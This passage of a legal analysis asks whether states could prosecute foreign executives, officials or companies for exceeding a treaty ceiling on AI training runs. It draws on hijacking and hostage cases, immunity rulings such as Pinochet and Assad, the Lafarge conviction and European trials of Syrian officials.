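Scharf's best evidence was that the treaties on hijacking, attacks on diplomats, hostage-taking, torture and several other crimes let a party try any suspect it finds on its territory, with no exception for nationals of non-parties. The American statutes that implement them make no exception either. In the 1980s Jordan Paust, another American law professor, had called jurisdiction over non-party nationals under the hostages convention "highly suspect". Malvina Halberstam replied that terrorists often come from states that encourage or condone terrorism. If such a state could protect its nationals just by not joining, the treaty would be useless against the people it was meant for. An AI treaty would have the same problem, since a government that wanted its companies to build superintelligence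 would be the least likely to join.

Morris maintained the objection but explained these treaties as proposals for new customary law. The parties agree not to object when one of them tries another's nationals, and other states can accept the arrangement, reject it or say nothing. As far as she knew in 2001, no government had protested a prosecution under one of the terrorism treaties. If that continued, the jurisdiction would eventually become customary law and apply to all states.

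To show that a treaty alone does not create the power, Morris imagined one that gave every party universal jurisdiction over ordinary theft. States outside it would immediately object to foreign courts trying thefts committed on their soil, and she thought their objection would succeed. States had accepted the hijacking treaties, by contrast, because hijacking was serious, concerned all of them, and was hard to control without cooperation.

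### Yunis and the later American cases

In June 1985 Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese man, and four others seized a Jordanian airliner in Beirut. They held the passengers for more than a day, then released them and blew up the plane. The FBI arrested Yunis at sea in 1987. An American jury convicted him of conspiracy, hostage-taking and air piracy, and he received 30 years in prison. Scharf, who worked on counter-terrorism at the State Department during the case, recalled that officials there saw it as an important precedent for trying nationals of countries that had not joined a treaty.

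Neither of the two main charges against Fawaz Yunis, who was Lebanese, depended on using a treaty alone against a national of a state outside it, which makes the case a weaker precedent. Lebanon had not joined the hostages convention, but there were Americans among the hostages. In *Pretrial Memorandum Order No. 4*, the trial judge, Parker, relied on both universal jurisdiction and the victims' nationality, and wrote that using both made the case stronger. The appeal court needed only the victims' nationality. It held that the hostage-taking statute applied because two passengers were US citizens, according to *United States of America v. Fawaz Yunis*, a summary by the UN's crime office, UNODC. On the hijacking charge, Lebanon had no ground for complaint because it was a party to the relevant treaty.

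Scharf's other examples have similar gaps. Omar Rezaq, a Palestinian, hijacked an Egyptian airliner in 1985, and Palestine was not a party to the hijacking convention. But Americans were among the passengers he shot. Morris adds that the United States did not recognise a Palestinian state, so it had no Palestinian state's protest to consider. In several cases in the 1990s, American courts used the hostages convention against Chinese smugglers, although China had not yet joined it. The smugglers had held their captives inside the United States, so the courts had ordinary territorial jurisdiction.

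In United States v. Marino-Garcia, American courts tried Honduran and Colombian sailors whom the Coast Guard had caught with marijuana on the high seas. According to Scharf, the court relied on the law of the sea convention, which neither Honduras nor Colombia had joined. This case comes closer to a real test, but the ships were legally stateless and outside any country's territory, unlike a data centre in Texas.

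More recently, a US court convicted a former Gambian soldier of torture, the first conviction of a foreigner under the US torture statute (Smith 2026, *Coming to a Courtroom Near You*). The case is also a poor guide to new treaty offences, because customary international law already covers torture.

The best test is the case of Ali Mohamed Ali, a Somali who negotiated a $1.7 million ransom for the pirates holding a Danish-owned ship in 2008. In 2011, when Ali was education minister of the breakaway region of Somaliland, American prosecutors invited him to a fake education conference in North Carolina and arrested him on arrival. The case had no link to the United States, and Somalia had not signed the hostages convention, according to Courthouse News. The D.C. Circuit (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington, still allowed the hostage-taking charges to go to trial.

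This supports Scharf, but the court mainly decided a question of American law. Congress had clearly made hostage-taking abroad a crime for anyone later found in the United States, and American judges apply a clear statute even if it conflicts with international law. The judges thought the statute probably did reflect international law, but they did not have to settle the point. Prosecutions without any link are also unusual. According to a Harvard Law Review note on the case, *United States v. Ali* (2014), prosecutors had almost never brought one even for piracy, the oldest universal crime.

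The court did throw out one charge, conspiracy to commit piracy. The international definition of piracy covers helping pirates but not conspiring with them, and the judges would not use universal jurisdiction to go beyond that definition. If an AI treaty covered ordering a training run and helping with one, but not conspiracy, a court might likewise refuse to try a foreigner for planning a run that never took place.

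None of these cases shows what happens when the suspect's government protests. Lebanon and Somalia had weak governments and little reason to defend a hijacker or a pirates' negotiator, whereas the United States would have strong reasons to defend the head of one of its largest companies.

### The negotiations on crimes against humanity

States are arguing about the same issue in the negotiations for a convention on crimes against humanity. The UN General Assembly set the timetable in Resolution 79/122 of December 2024. A preparatory committee met in January 2026 and will meet again in 2027. *Towards A Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of Crimes Against Humanity* (Bekou, 2025) puts the first session of the treaty conference in early 2028 and the second in 2029. *Symposium on Prosecuting Asia-Pacific Crimes* (Schuetze and Wetzel, 2026), an analysis by two Amnesty International staff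 members, says the talks may run into 2030.

The starting text comes from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Four of its articles, which largely follow the torture convention, decide what happens to a foreign suspect:

- Draft article 7 sets out the grounds of jurisdiction, including over any suspect who is present and whom the party does not extradite or surrender to an international court.
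- Draft article 9 covers custody and requires the party to notify the other states that might have jurisdiction immediately.
- Draft article 10 contains the duty to prosecute or extradite.
- Draft article 13 covers extradition. The party holding the suspect must give "due consideration" to a request from the state where the crime took place, and must consult any state whose request it may refuse.

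These articles give no state a prior claim. A government can ask for its national back and be heard, but the state holding the suspect decides.

About 65 states and the European Union proposed changes, which became public in June 2026. China would delete the part of article 7 that covers suspects who are merely present, along with the paragraph that preserves wider jurisdiction under national law, leaving only territory and nationality as grounds for jurisdiction. Singapore would keep the clause on present suspects but limit it to nationals of states that have joined the treaty, because it regards this jurisdiction as created by the treaty. Türkiye proposes the same limit and would also give priority to states linked to the crime by territory or nationality. Iran wants "due regard" for the state with the closest connection. Japan would limit the duty to prosecute, which the preamble mentions,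 to crimes with a territorial link. South Korea broadly supports the text as it stands.

Schuetze and Wetzel oppose all such limits. They argue that international law does not rank grounds of jurisdiction and that the torture convention works without a ranking. If states with closer ties to the case had priority, a court holding a suspect might have to wait for a reply that never came, or send the person to a country that did not really intend to hold a trial. A government could also use its priority to protect its own people. Amnesty considers a suspect's freedom to travel a strong sign that the authorities at home are not seriously pursuing the case. Schuetze and Wetzel also say that crimes against humanity injure all states, so any of them may act.

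These are good arguments against giving priority to states with closer ties to a case. They are weaker against Singapore's objection that non-parties never agreed to the arrangement. Amnesty also relies on a shared injury, which is much easier to see in a massacre than in a training run.

Singapore's limit would also do more damage in an AI treaty than in the new convention on crimes against humanity. Even if that convention excluded nationals of non-parties, a state could still rely on customary law to try them. No customary law covers AI development offences, so if the AI treaty covered only nationals of parties, France could not try the American executive.

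Türkiye's priority rule would probably have the same result. The United States would have the first claim on the executive through both territory and nationality. But the run was legal in Texas, so American courts could not prosecute the executive or even request extradition. A priority rule in an AI treaty would need an exception for cases where the state with the closer connection has not made the conduct a crime.

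### Whether France could try the executive

A French court would probably accept the case if Parliament had clearly given it jurisdiction, because judges tend to follow their own country's statutes, as the American judges did in Ali's case. The court's acceptance would not settle whether France was breaking international law. The United States could protest, but it could take France to the International Court of Justice only if both states had consented to that court's jurisdiction.

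On Morris's view, the answer would depend on whether an oversized training run is more like hijacking or more like theft. Supporters of the treaty could argue that such a run meets all the conditions that made states accept the hijacking treaties, because a dangerous enough AI system would threaten every country and no country can prevent one alone. The United States would dispute these claims about danger. It would see the run as a lawful business activity on its own soil and would object as promptly as the states in Morris's example of theft.

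An American protest would also carry special weight. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that a treaty rule can become custom quickly only if it has extensive support, including from the states whose interests it particularly affects. Few states, if any, would be more affected by a limit on AI training than the United States. Even if the rule became custom over many years, a state that had objected from the beginning could claim to be exempt, as Morris expected the United States to do with the ICC.

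France would still have a reasonable defence. It could cite the Lotus case and half a century of treaties, most of which the United States has joined and used. In 1988 the State Department told the Senate that universal jurisdiction exists whenever a treaty lets a state prosecute any offender it finds and does not extradite. The United States would find it awkward to abandon that position, and Scharf warned that doing so could help terrorists and drug traffickers in American courts. On balance, the trial would be legally arguable but open to a serious challenge, stronger than any the existing treaties have met.

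Part of Morris's analysis suggests that national courts are a better choice than an international one. She worried that the ICC would end up ruling on disputes between governments. If a French court convicted the executive, the United States could dismiss the verdict as one state's opinion. An international tribunal's judgment would be harder to dismiss, so the United States would have more reason to fight the tribunal itself.

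If a French engineer had knowingly helped with the run in Texas, France could prosecute the engineer as its own national, without relying on universal jurisdiction, and the United States would have little basis to object. AI companies recruit internationally, so jurisdiction based on nationality might reach a good number of their staff.

### Fair notice when the run was legal at home

Even if France has jurisdiction, the executive could argue that the trial is unfair. Criminal law generally forbids punishing people for acts they could not have known were crimes. The United States used to object to prosecutions based on the victim's nationality partly for this reason. Parker explained in the Yunis case that it feared Americans abroad would be tried for things they did not know were illegal. He thought this fear did not apply to crimes that the whole world condemns, such as hijacking, because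 everyone knows they are crimes.

The judges in Ali's case answered a similar complaint by citing the hostages convention. In their view, it had given worldwide notice that any party might prosecute hostage-takers, even those whose own state had not joined. The trial judge, who had dismissed the charges, called the issue "an incredibly difficult legal question" in *United States v. Ali*.

If a treaty is enough to give notice, the executive had notice. The head of a company planning such a large training run will have heard of the treaty and probably taken legal advice on it. But Ali could have known that holding sailors for ransom was wrong even without a treaty. People have no similar common knowledge about training runs, since a run above the limit looks the same as one below it. The executive would be assuming, as most people do, that an act that is legal where they live will not put them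 in prison in another country.

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds France, bars retroactive convictions, and courts applying it ask whether the accused could have foreseen the liability. France would therefore need to have the offence in force, with worldwide reach, before the run began. Similarly, U.S. prosecutors could not charge Yunis under a broader 1986 law against terrorist attacks on Americans abroad because the hijacking took place in 1985, according to the U.S. Senate's *International Terrorism* (1989).

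Texas allowed the run but did not require it, so the company could have obeyed the treaty without breaking American law. That would help the prosecution. The executive's defence would be much stronger if the US government had ordered the run.

Drafters could reduce the problem by having the treaty's staff write to every company able to exceed the ceiling, including those in countries that have not joined. The letter would warn the company's directors that exceeding the ceiling would put them at risk of arrest in the territory of any party. Prosecutors could then produce the letter in court to show that the directors had been warned.

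The other way is to create a second offence of selling or operating a prohibited model within a party's territory. If the American company offered its model to customers in France, part of the conduct would take place there, so France could rely on ordinary territorial jurisdiction, and Kirsch's principle about obeying local law would fit much better. The offence would not cover a company that kept the model for its own use, which is a serious gap because a developer might well keep its most dangerous systems in-house.

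### If the United States or China joined

If the United States joined, most of these difficulties would disappear for American suspects. The run would be a crime in Texas, the executive could not claim to be surprised, and the United States would have agreed in advance to trials in other parties' courts. France would normally extradite the executive if the United States asked, and French courts would have a role only if the American authorities did nothing.

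If China joined and the United States did not, the executive's legal position would hardly change, since China cannot consent for the United States. Wider membership would make the rule look more like emerging custom, but American objections would still be an obstacle. Chinese developers would be easier to try abroad. However, China might refuse to join unless this clause is removed, since it wants the equivalent clause removed from the crimes against humanity convention. It did join the torture convention, which contains such a clause, so its opposition may not be absolute.

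If the United States joined the treaty and China did not, courts in Europe or America would be trying Chinese executives over China's objections. The United States has used treaty-based jurisdiction this way before, but against suspects whose governments had far less power to respond than China has.

If the United States and China both joined, a company might move to a country outside the treaty to escape the ceiling, but its American and Chinese staff would still be liable at home. Parties would need universal jurisdiction only for nationals of countries that had not joined. Those governments could raise the same legal objection as the United States, but would have less power to get other states to accept it.

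## Officials with immunity and companies as defendants

Immunity can stop a trial even when the court has jurisdiction. International law grants it to some foreign officials, on the principle that states are equal and should not judge one another in their own courts. Personal immunity protects a few top office-holders completely, but only while they hold office. Functional immunity protects people for acts they performed on behalf of a state, and it continues after they leave office. The American executive in the example case has neither, because approving a company's training run is private business, but might have immunity if the run had been a government project.

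### Yerodia, Pinochet and Assad

In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued an international arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, accusing him of inciting the killing of Tutsis in speeches he gave in 1998. The judge relied on a universal jurisdiction law that Belgium repealed in 2003. Congo sued Belgium in the International Court of Justice. In February 2002, in the Arrest Warrant case, the court ruled by 13 votes to 3 that the warrant violated Yerodia's immunity, even though nobody had arrested him. The court reasoned that a foreign minister has to travel and speak for the state, and that the threat of arrest would interfere with that. It found no exception for war crimes or crimes against humanity in the practice of states. Congo had dropped its objection to universal jurisdiction itself, so the court did not rule on it.

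The court added that immunity did not mean impunity. A minister's own country could still prosecute or waive the immunity, and some international courts could also prosecute. Once the minister had left office, foreign courts could try acts committed before or after the term, and private acts committed during it. The judgment left unclear whether an atrocity ordered in office could ever count as private.

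The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had already considered the immunity of a former ruler, and had relied on a treaty. In October 1998 London police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's military ruler from 1973 to 1990, at the request of the Spanish judge Baltasar Garzón, who was using a broad jurisdiction law that Spain later narrowed. The Lords ruled against Pinochet that November. They set the ruling aside because one judge had links to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case, and seven judges reheard the case.

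In March 1999 six of the seven Law Lords held that Pinochet had no immunity for torture committed after 8 December 1988, by which time the torture convention bound Britain, Spain and Chile. The convention defines torture as a crime committed by officials or with their involvement. If officials could claim functional immunity for it, foreign courts could hardly ever try anyone under the convention, so most of the judges concluded that the three states must have given up that immunity. The judges excluded most of the charges because torture abroad had become a crime in British law only in September 1988. A magistrate approved extradition on the rest, but in March 2000 the home secretary, Jack Straw, released Pinochet on health grounds. Chilean courts later charged him, but he died in 2006 without a conviction.

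French judges issued a warrant for Bashar al-Assad on 13 November 2023, while he was still president of Syria. A woman with French and Syrian nationality had complained about two sarin attacks near Damascus in August 2013, and the judges suspected Assad of complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the warrant, reasoning that gassing one's own population is not a normal function of a president and that Syria would never prosecute him.

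France's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, disagreed in its *Ruling of 25 July 2025* (2025). It held that personal immunity covers everything a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister does, in public or in private, and that customary international law makes no exception for international crimes. This applied whether or not France still recognised Assad as president. Although Assad had fallen from power in December 2024, the judges assessed the warrant as of the day it was issued and annulled it.

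They also pointed out that Assad's personal immunity had ended with his presidency, so a new warrant would be valid. Investigating judges issued one four days later, according to *Assad targeted by new French arrest warrant*. They already had a warrant from January 2025 over a bombing in Deraa that killed a French-Syrian civilian, *Assad trial in France* reported. Assad has been living in exile in Russia and has not been arrested.

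On the same day in July 2025, the Court of Cassation held that functional immunity does not protect anyone from prosecution for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The defendant was Adib Mayaleh, a former governor of Syria's central bank who also has French nationality. FIDH (2025), a human rights federation and civil party in the case, welcomed the decision as a landmark. According to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, French prosecutors accuse Mayaleh of supporting the manufacture of chemical weapons, so the ruling covers officials who help a state programme through administrative work.

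The ruling on Assad also left the other suspects in the sarin case open to prosecution. One was Bassam al-Hassan, a general and presidential adviser who had been wanted in France since November 2023, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former Assad adviser extradited from Syria to France over 2013 chemical attack*. Lebanon arrested al-Hassan in November 2026 and extradited him on 2 December. French prosecutors charged him the next day with complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity, as *France charges Syria ex-general over chemical weapons use* (2026) reported.

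### The list of crimes that lift functional immunity

On 15 May 2026 the International Law Commission adopted 17 draft articles on the immunity of state officials. Draft article 6 lifts functional immunity for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture and enforced disappearance. It also covers three later additions listed in the Lieber Institute's *ILC Draft Articles on Immunity of State Officials* (2026): aggression, slavery and the slave trade. The draft makes no exceptions to personal immunity. It does not bind states, though they could turn it into a treaty.

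An AI development offence is not on the list and would be hard to add. *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction* (Oyarzábal, 2025) describes how the drafters chose the crimes. They wanted precise definitions, which a ceiling in FLOP would provide. But it was also stressed that the list should contain only crimes for which international law itself makes individuals responsible, not those that treaties merely oblige states to punish. An AI offence copied from the hijacking treaties would be in the second group. The drafters left out terrorism, despite the many treaties on it, because states still dispute its definition.

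Even the existing list of exceptions is controversial. The International Law Commission (2026), which normally works by consensus, took a recorded vote on the article on 28 April. Members voted 23 to 4 in favour, with 3 abstentions, according to Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin in *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission*. The Indian member, Bimal Patel, argued that many of the court cases cited for the exceptions had other explanations, such as a state's consent, a special treaty or a crime committed on the court's own territory. Pinochet's case fits that description. The Nicaraguan member feared political prosecutions of officials from developing countries, and the Chinese member wanted to protect sovereignty and state consent.

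Evgeny Zagaynov, the Russian member, counted 54 states that had commented on the article at the UN. Fedorov and his colleagues worked as Zagaynov's assistants, so the count comes from an opponent of the article. Eight states thought the article reflected customary law and 15 thought it did not, which suggests that most took no clear position. Hua Deng, a Chinese legal scholar, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026) that such silence may reflect a belief that immunity still applies. In October 2026 the head of the Russian foreign ministry's legal department rejected any exceptions to immunity, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI.

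### Officials, executives and contractors in an AI case

Suppose the US Department of Energy, not a company, had carried out the run in Texas, and the programme's director later visited Paris. The director would have a strong claim to functional immunity, because the run would have been an official act, the United States has not joined the treaty, and no customary exception covers AI development.

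Whether the energy secretary has immunity might depend on which country's courts hear the case. The French court limits personal immunity to three offices, but the International Court of Justice introduced those offices with the words "such as", which suggests that others could qualify. Judges in London have since granted immunity to a serving Israeli defence minister and a Chinese commerce minister. A government could also protect an ordinary executive for one trip by including them in an official delegation, because many states give immunity during the visit to members of a delegation they have agreed to receive.

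Government contractors are harder to classify. Suppose the Pentagon had paid the company to carry out the run for a military system. The International Law Commission's *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction* (2015) defines an official act as one that a state official performs "in the exercise of State authority". An executive who sells computing to a ministry does not obviously exercise state authority. But under the Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a private person's conduct counts as the state's if that person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The executive's lawyers would argue that anyone whose acts count as American state acts should share the state's immunity. Prosecutors would answer that the 2001 rules determine when a state is responsible for a wrong and do not settle who shares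 its immunity.

In 2021, an American federal appeals court rejected a similar claim from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sold spyware to governments. WhatsApp had sued NSO for hacking, and NSO argued that it shared its customers' immunity. That was a civil suit against a company, decided under an American statute, so it would give a French criminal court only limited guidance. The French judges would probably look at how closely the government controlled the work. A contract that fixed a price and a delivery date would look like ordinary commerce. If military officers had chosen the size of the run, supervised the site and classified the results, the executive would look much more like an official.

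The US government could support the executive by claiming immunity on the executive's behalf. Under the Commission's draft, a state that takes a foreign official into custody must immediately notify the official's government, which can then invoke or waive immunity, as Fife (2026) explained in *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*. A government that invokes immunity may take on responsibility for what the official did. The International Court of Justice observed in 2008 that it does, but the drafters, who considered adding a rule saying so, thought the question too unsettled. A party to the treaty would be admitting a breach if it accepted responsibility for the run, but the United States, as a non-party, could accept responsibility without admitting one.

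### What a treaty clause could remove

The Harvard Sussex rule that official capacity is no defence would not be enough for an AI treaty. A defence concerns guilt, whereas immunity prevents the court from hearing the case. The French judges noted that the Chemical Weapons Convention contains nothing about immunities, and they accepted that a head of state could lose immunity through international rules binding on the states concerned. An AI treaty would therefore need an express clause removing immunity. The Lords inferred such a rule for torture, but the drafters of an AI treaty could not count on judges to do the same. Private companies can also commit an AI development offence, so there would still be plenty of people to punish under the treaty if officials kept their immunity.

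Article 27 of the Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021) could serve as a model. It provides that official capacity does not excuse a crime and that immunities do not bar a trial. A similar clause could completely remove functional immunity between the parties. It could also remove personal immunity, but governments would probably resist letting each other's courts try their leaders.

*Responsibility Affirmed, Trial Deferred* (Dere, 2026) examines a compromise in the statute of the new tribunal for aggression against Ukraine. Official position does not relieve anyone of responsibility, but a head of state, head of government or foreign minister cannot stand trial until they leave office. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule without delaying many trials, since these officials rarely manage a training programme themselves.

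No clause could remove the immunity of a non-party's officials, because that immunity belongs to their state under customary law and only their state can waive it. Scharf's argument from the Lotus case would not help France, because immunity is a rule that prohibits the trial. The immunity could give a non-party government a reason to take over a project, or at least to put its staff under official direction, before they travel.

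### Companies as defendants

Prosecuting the company would avoid some of these difficulties. A company that does business in Europe may have money and property there even if its executives stay in their own country. State ownership would not necessarily protect a company. In 2024 an American appeals court held that Halkbank, a bank owned by the Turkish state, had no immunity from prosecution over its commercial dealings.

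The ICC cannot try companies because Article 25 of the Rome Statute limits its jurisdiction to natural persons. France proposed including companies at the 1998 Rome conference, but many national legal systems did not hold companies criminally liable. Under the principle of complementarity, a state whose law did not allow a company to be prosecuted would always have seemed unable to act, so the ICC could have stepped in every time. The negotiators ran out of time to agree on a solution, and France withdrew the proposal. International courts can try companies if states let them. In 2016, for example, the Special Tribunal for Lebanon convicted a newspaper company of contempt and fined it 6,000 euros.

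Most large European states now punish companies in some form. British courts have done so for well over a century. The Netherlands made companies liable for crimes in general in 1976. France, Belgium, Switzerland and Spain introduced corporate criminal liability between 1994 and 2010, though Spain limits it to listed offences. Italian criminal courts can hold companies liable, but the law calls this liability administrative. Germany has no corporate criminal liability, but its authorities can fine a company for a manager's crime and confiscate the profits from it.

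An AI treaty would have to allow for these differences. The Harvard Sussex draft did so by covering legal entities only as far as national law permitted, which would let some parties do nothing. The 1999 convention on terrorist financing is stricter, requiring each party to make companies liable but letting it choose between criminal, civil and administrative penalties. A similar rule for AI would let Germany impose a large fine without rewriting its criminal law.

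### The Lafarge case

France has gone furthest in prosecuting a large company for its conduct in a foreign war. Lafarge, a French cement maker, kept a factory running in northern Syria through the civil war. In 2013 and 2014 it paid about 5.6 million euros to armed groups, including Islamic State. Kiefer and Lavite (2026), who work for two organisations that campaigned for the prosecution, report in *An unprecedented verdict* that on 13 April 2026 the Paris Criminal Court convicted the company and eight people of financing terrorism and violating sanctions. The former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, received six years in prison and a fine of 225,000 euros. *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* reports that the judges found he had approved the principle of doing business with terrorist groups, and that they ordered his immediate imprisonment.

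The verdict was open to appeal, according to Global Cement's *Lafarge found guilty*. Lafarge also remained under separate investigation for complicity in crimes against humanity, according to Impunity Watch's *French Cement Giant Lafarge Convicted of Financing Terrorism in Syria*. The Court of Cassation had allowed that charge in 2021, holding that a company can be an accomplice if it knows its payments will help such crimes, even if its only aim is to keep trading. That reasoning would suit an AI offence based on knowledge of the size of a training run.

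The case is a weaker precedent on jurisdiction. Lafarge is a French company, its senior executives were French, and they took important decisions at its Paris headquarters. France could try the company on the basis of nationality and territory, without relying on universal jurisdiction. The case does not show that a French court could try an American company for a run in Texas. A treaty would have to create that power and define when a company counts as present in a country. An office or a branch would be an obvious test, but a local subsidiary is legally a separate company and may have had nothing to do with the run.

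### What a court could take from an AI company

Lafarge was fined 1.125 million euros, the maximum. French law normally caps a company's fine at five times the maximum for an individual, which is 225,000 euros for terrorist financing, the amount Lafont was also fined. Such a sum would be trivial for an AI company. Assuming each chip rents for two dollars an hour, the run in the example case would cost about 560 million dollars, and a fine the size of Lafarge's would add roughly a quarter of one per cent. Parliament would have to set a higher maximum for the AI offence, perhaps a share of worldwide turnover. The European Union's AI Act already allows fines of up to seven per cent of turnover for prohibited uses of AI.

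Confiscation can cost a company more than a fine. Al Jazeera's *French court rules cement giant Lafarge guilty of funding Syrian terrorism* (2026) reported that the court also ordered the confiscation of 30 million euros of Lafarge's assets. In 2022, Lafarge pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to support the same groups and agreed to pay 778 million dollars, most of it as forfeiture.

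If the treaty and French law gave it these powers, a French court could confiscate an American AI company's bank accounts, its servers and its shares in a French subsidiary. It could also seize, as the product of the crime, a copy of the prohibited model stored in a French data centre. French law also lets courts ban a convicted company from an activity or exclude it from public contracts. For a company with many European customers, losing the market could matter more than the fine.

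The court could enforce its judgment only against property it could reach. Most other EU states would enforce a French confiscation order, but American courts do not collect foreign criminal fines. A company could move its money out of Europe before the trial, so prosecutors would need to freeze it early. The company could also keep using the original model, which would still be in Texas.

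## How European courts convicted Syrian officials

In March 2011 Syrians began to protest against the government of Bashar al-Assad, and his security services responded with mass arrests, torture and killing. In January 2022 a German court sentenced a colonel from one of those services to life in prison. Courts in France, the Netherlands and Austria have convicted others. These cases are the best available evidence of what national courts can do about crimes in a country whose government refuses to cooperate.

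### Why the cases went to national courts

Syria never joined the Rome Statute, so the ICC could try Syrian officials only if the UN Security Council referred the situation to it. France proposed a referral in May 2014, and thirteen of the council's fifteen members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it. Syria's own courts answered to the government whose officials would have been on trial.

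By then many Syrians were seeking asylum in Europe, including survivors of the prisons and a smaller number of people who had worked in them. Germany took in the most, and since 2002 its Code of Crimes against International Law has let German courts try genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes committed anywhere, even if the crime has no link to Germany. Prosecutors may decline a case when the suspect is not in the country and is unlikely to come.

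To convict someone of a crime against humanity, a court needs proof of both the defendant's acts and the wider attack on civilians. Proving the attack takes years, but most of the evidence is the same for every defendant from the same conflict, so investigators can start collecting it before they have a suspect.

### Gathering evidence before there was a suspect

Germany's federal prosecutor opened a structural investigation of the Syrian government in September 2011, six months after the protests began. Investigators wanted to establish which agencies ran which prisons, who commanded them and what happened inside, and to keep the evidence until a suspect turned up. France later opened a structural investigation too. Germany now has separate ones for the Assad government, Syrian rebel groups and Islamic State, according to the *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026), a survey by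 the Geneva-based human rights organisation TRIAL International and its partners.

Much of the early evidence came from refugees. German asylum officials asked Syrians whether they had witnessed war crimes, and passed thousands of leads to the federal police. Few of these leads could support a charge by themselves, but when detectives identified a suspect linked to a particular prison, they could go back to refugees who had been held there.

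The best-known evidence came from a Syrian military police photographer, code-named "Caesar", whose job was to photograph the bodies of people who had died in detention. He copied the pictures, smuggled them out and fled in 2013. In 2015, Human Rights Watch counted 28,707 photographs of at least 6,786 dead detainees in the collection. Many of the bodies carried one number for the detainee and another for the security branch that had held the person, so investigators could link deaths to particular prisons. German prosecutors received the original files in 2017 and asked a forensic specialist in Cologne to examine them for signs of beating and starvation. The photographer gave his name, Farid al-Madhan, only in 2025, after Assad had fallen.

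Survivors who could describe beatings usually could not know who had ordered the campaign of arrests. Government documents supplied some of that information. The Commission for International Justice and Accountability, a non-profit organisation, sent Syrian investigators into offices that government forces had abandoned. By 2016 they had brought out more than 600,000 pages, including instructions from a crisis committee in Damascus to arrest protest organisers and reports sent back from the provinces.

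In December 2016 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, set up an evidence body for Syria, the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism. The vote was 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions. The Mechanism collects and analyses evidence but cannot charge or try anyone. It shares the evidence with national prosecutors, provided that the trial will be fair and the defendant will not face the death penalty.

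European prosecutors also worked together. In 2018, France and Germany formed a joint investigation team to work on the Caesar files. In such a team, authorities from several countries sign an agreement that lets them exchange evidence directly, without a formal request for each item. Prosecutors from across Europe also meet twice a year in a network hosted by Eurojust, the EU agency for judicial cooperation, according to The Brussels Times' *European courts expand reach with universal jurisdiction over war crimes, genocide* (2026).

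### The Koblenz trial

Anwar Raslan headed investigations at Branch 251, an intelligence prison in Damascus also known as al-Khatib. He left Syria in 2012, sided with the opposition and reached Germany as a refugee in 2014. The following year he told Berlin police that he thought Syrian agents were following him, and described his old job to explain why. Eyad al-Gharib, a much more junior member of the same service, talked about his work in his asylum interview and again when police questioned him as a witness.

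German police arrested both men on 12 February 2019. The same day, French police arrested Abdulhamid Chaban, a former intelligence reservist, near Paris as part of the joint investigation.

Raslan and al-Gharib went on trial in Koblenz in April 2020. The proof of the attack on civilians came from experts, documents and the Caesar photographs. Survivors described the cells and interrogations at Branch 251, and a man who had worked on burials described mass graves. In February 2021 the court convicted al-Gharib of aiding crimes against humanity because he had helped take at least 30 arrested protesters to the prison, knowing what happened there. It sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

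Raslan's part of the trial took 108 days, with more than 80 witnesses. He denied torturing anyone or telling others to do so, according to The Nomad Today's *Syrian colonel convicted of crimes against humanity in Germany*. The judges found him to be a joint perpetrator because he had supervised the interrogations and knew how his staff conducted them. They did not have to find that he had beaten prisoners himself. Prosecutors had charged him with 58 killings, and the court found 27 proved. It sentenced him to life in prison on 13 January 2022.

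The French case went much more slowly. Chaban's lawyers argued that France could prosecute crimes against humanity only if they were also crimes under Syrian law, which had no such offence. In November 2021 the Court of Cassation agreed. It then annulled its own decision because nobody had told FIDH, a civil party, about the hearing. In May 2023 it ruled the other way, holding that Syrian law need only punish the underlying acts, such as murder and rape. The investigating judges finished investigating in August 2025. At the end of that year, nearly seven years after the arrests and nearly four after Raslan's conviction, they still had to decide whether to send Chaban to trial.

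If the French parliament attached the same condition to an AI development offence, French courts could not convict the executive in the example case. Every country punishes the acts involved in torture under some name, but nothing about the training run was a crime in Texas.

### Convictions in Frankfurt, The Hague and Vienna

These are the main European convictions of people who served the Assad government or militias allied with it:

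| Date | Court | Defendant | Convicted of | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2021 | Koblenz | Eyad al-Gharib, junior intelligence officer | Aiding crimes against humanity | 4 years 6 months |
| 13 January 2022 | Koblenz | Anwar Raslan, head of investigations at Branch 251 | Crimes against humanity, including murder and torture | Life |
| 24 May 2024 | Paris | Ali Mamlouk, Jamil Hassan and Abdel Salam Mahmoud, all absent | Complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes | Life |
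| 3 June 2025 | Stuttgart | Ammar A., militia member | Crimes against humanity and war crimes | Life |
| 16 June 2025 | Frankfurt | Alaa M., military hospital doctor | Crimes against humanity and war crimes, including murder and torture | Life, then preventive detention |
| 27 August 2025 | The Hague, on appeal | Mustafa A., militia leader | Crimes against humanity and war crimes | 13 years |
| 15 June 2026 | The Hague | Head of a militia's interrogation unit | Crimes against humanity, including torture and rape | 26 years |
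| 6 July 2026 | Vienna | Khaled al-Halabi, intelligence chief in Raqqa | Torture, grievous bodily harm, serious coercion and sexual offences | 8 years |
| 6 July 2026 | Vienna | Musab Abu Rukbah, police officer in Raqqa | Grievous bodily harm, serious coercion and sexual offences | 8 years |

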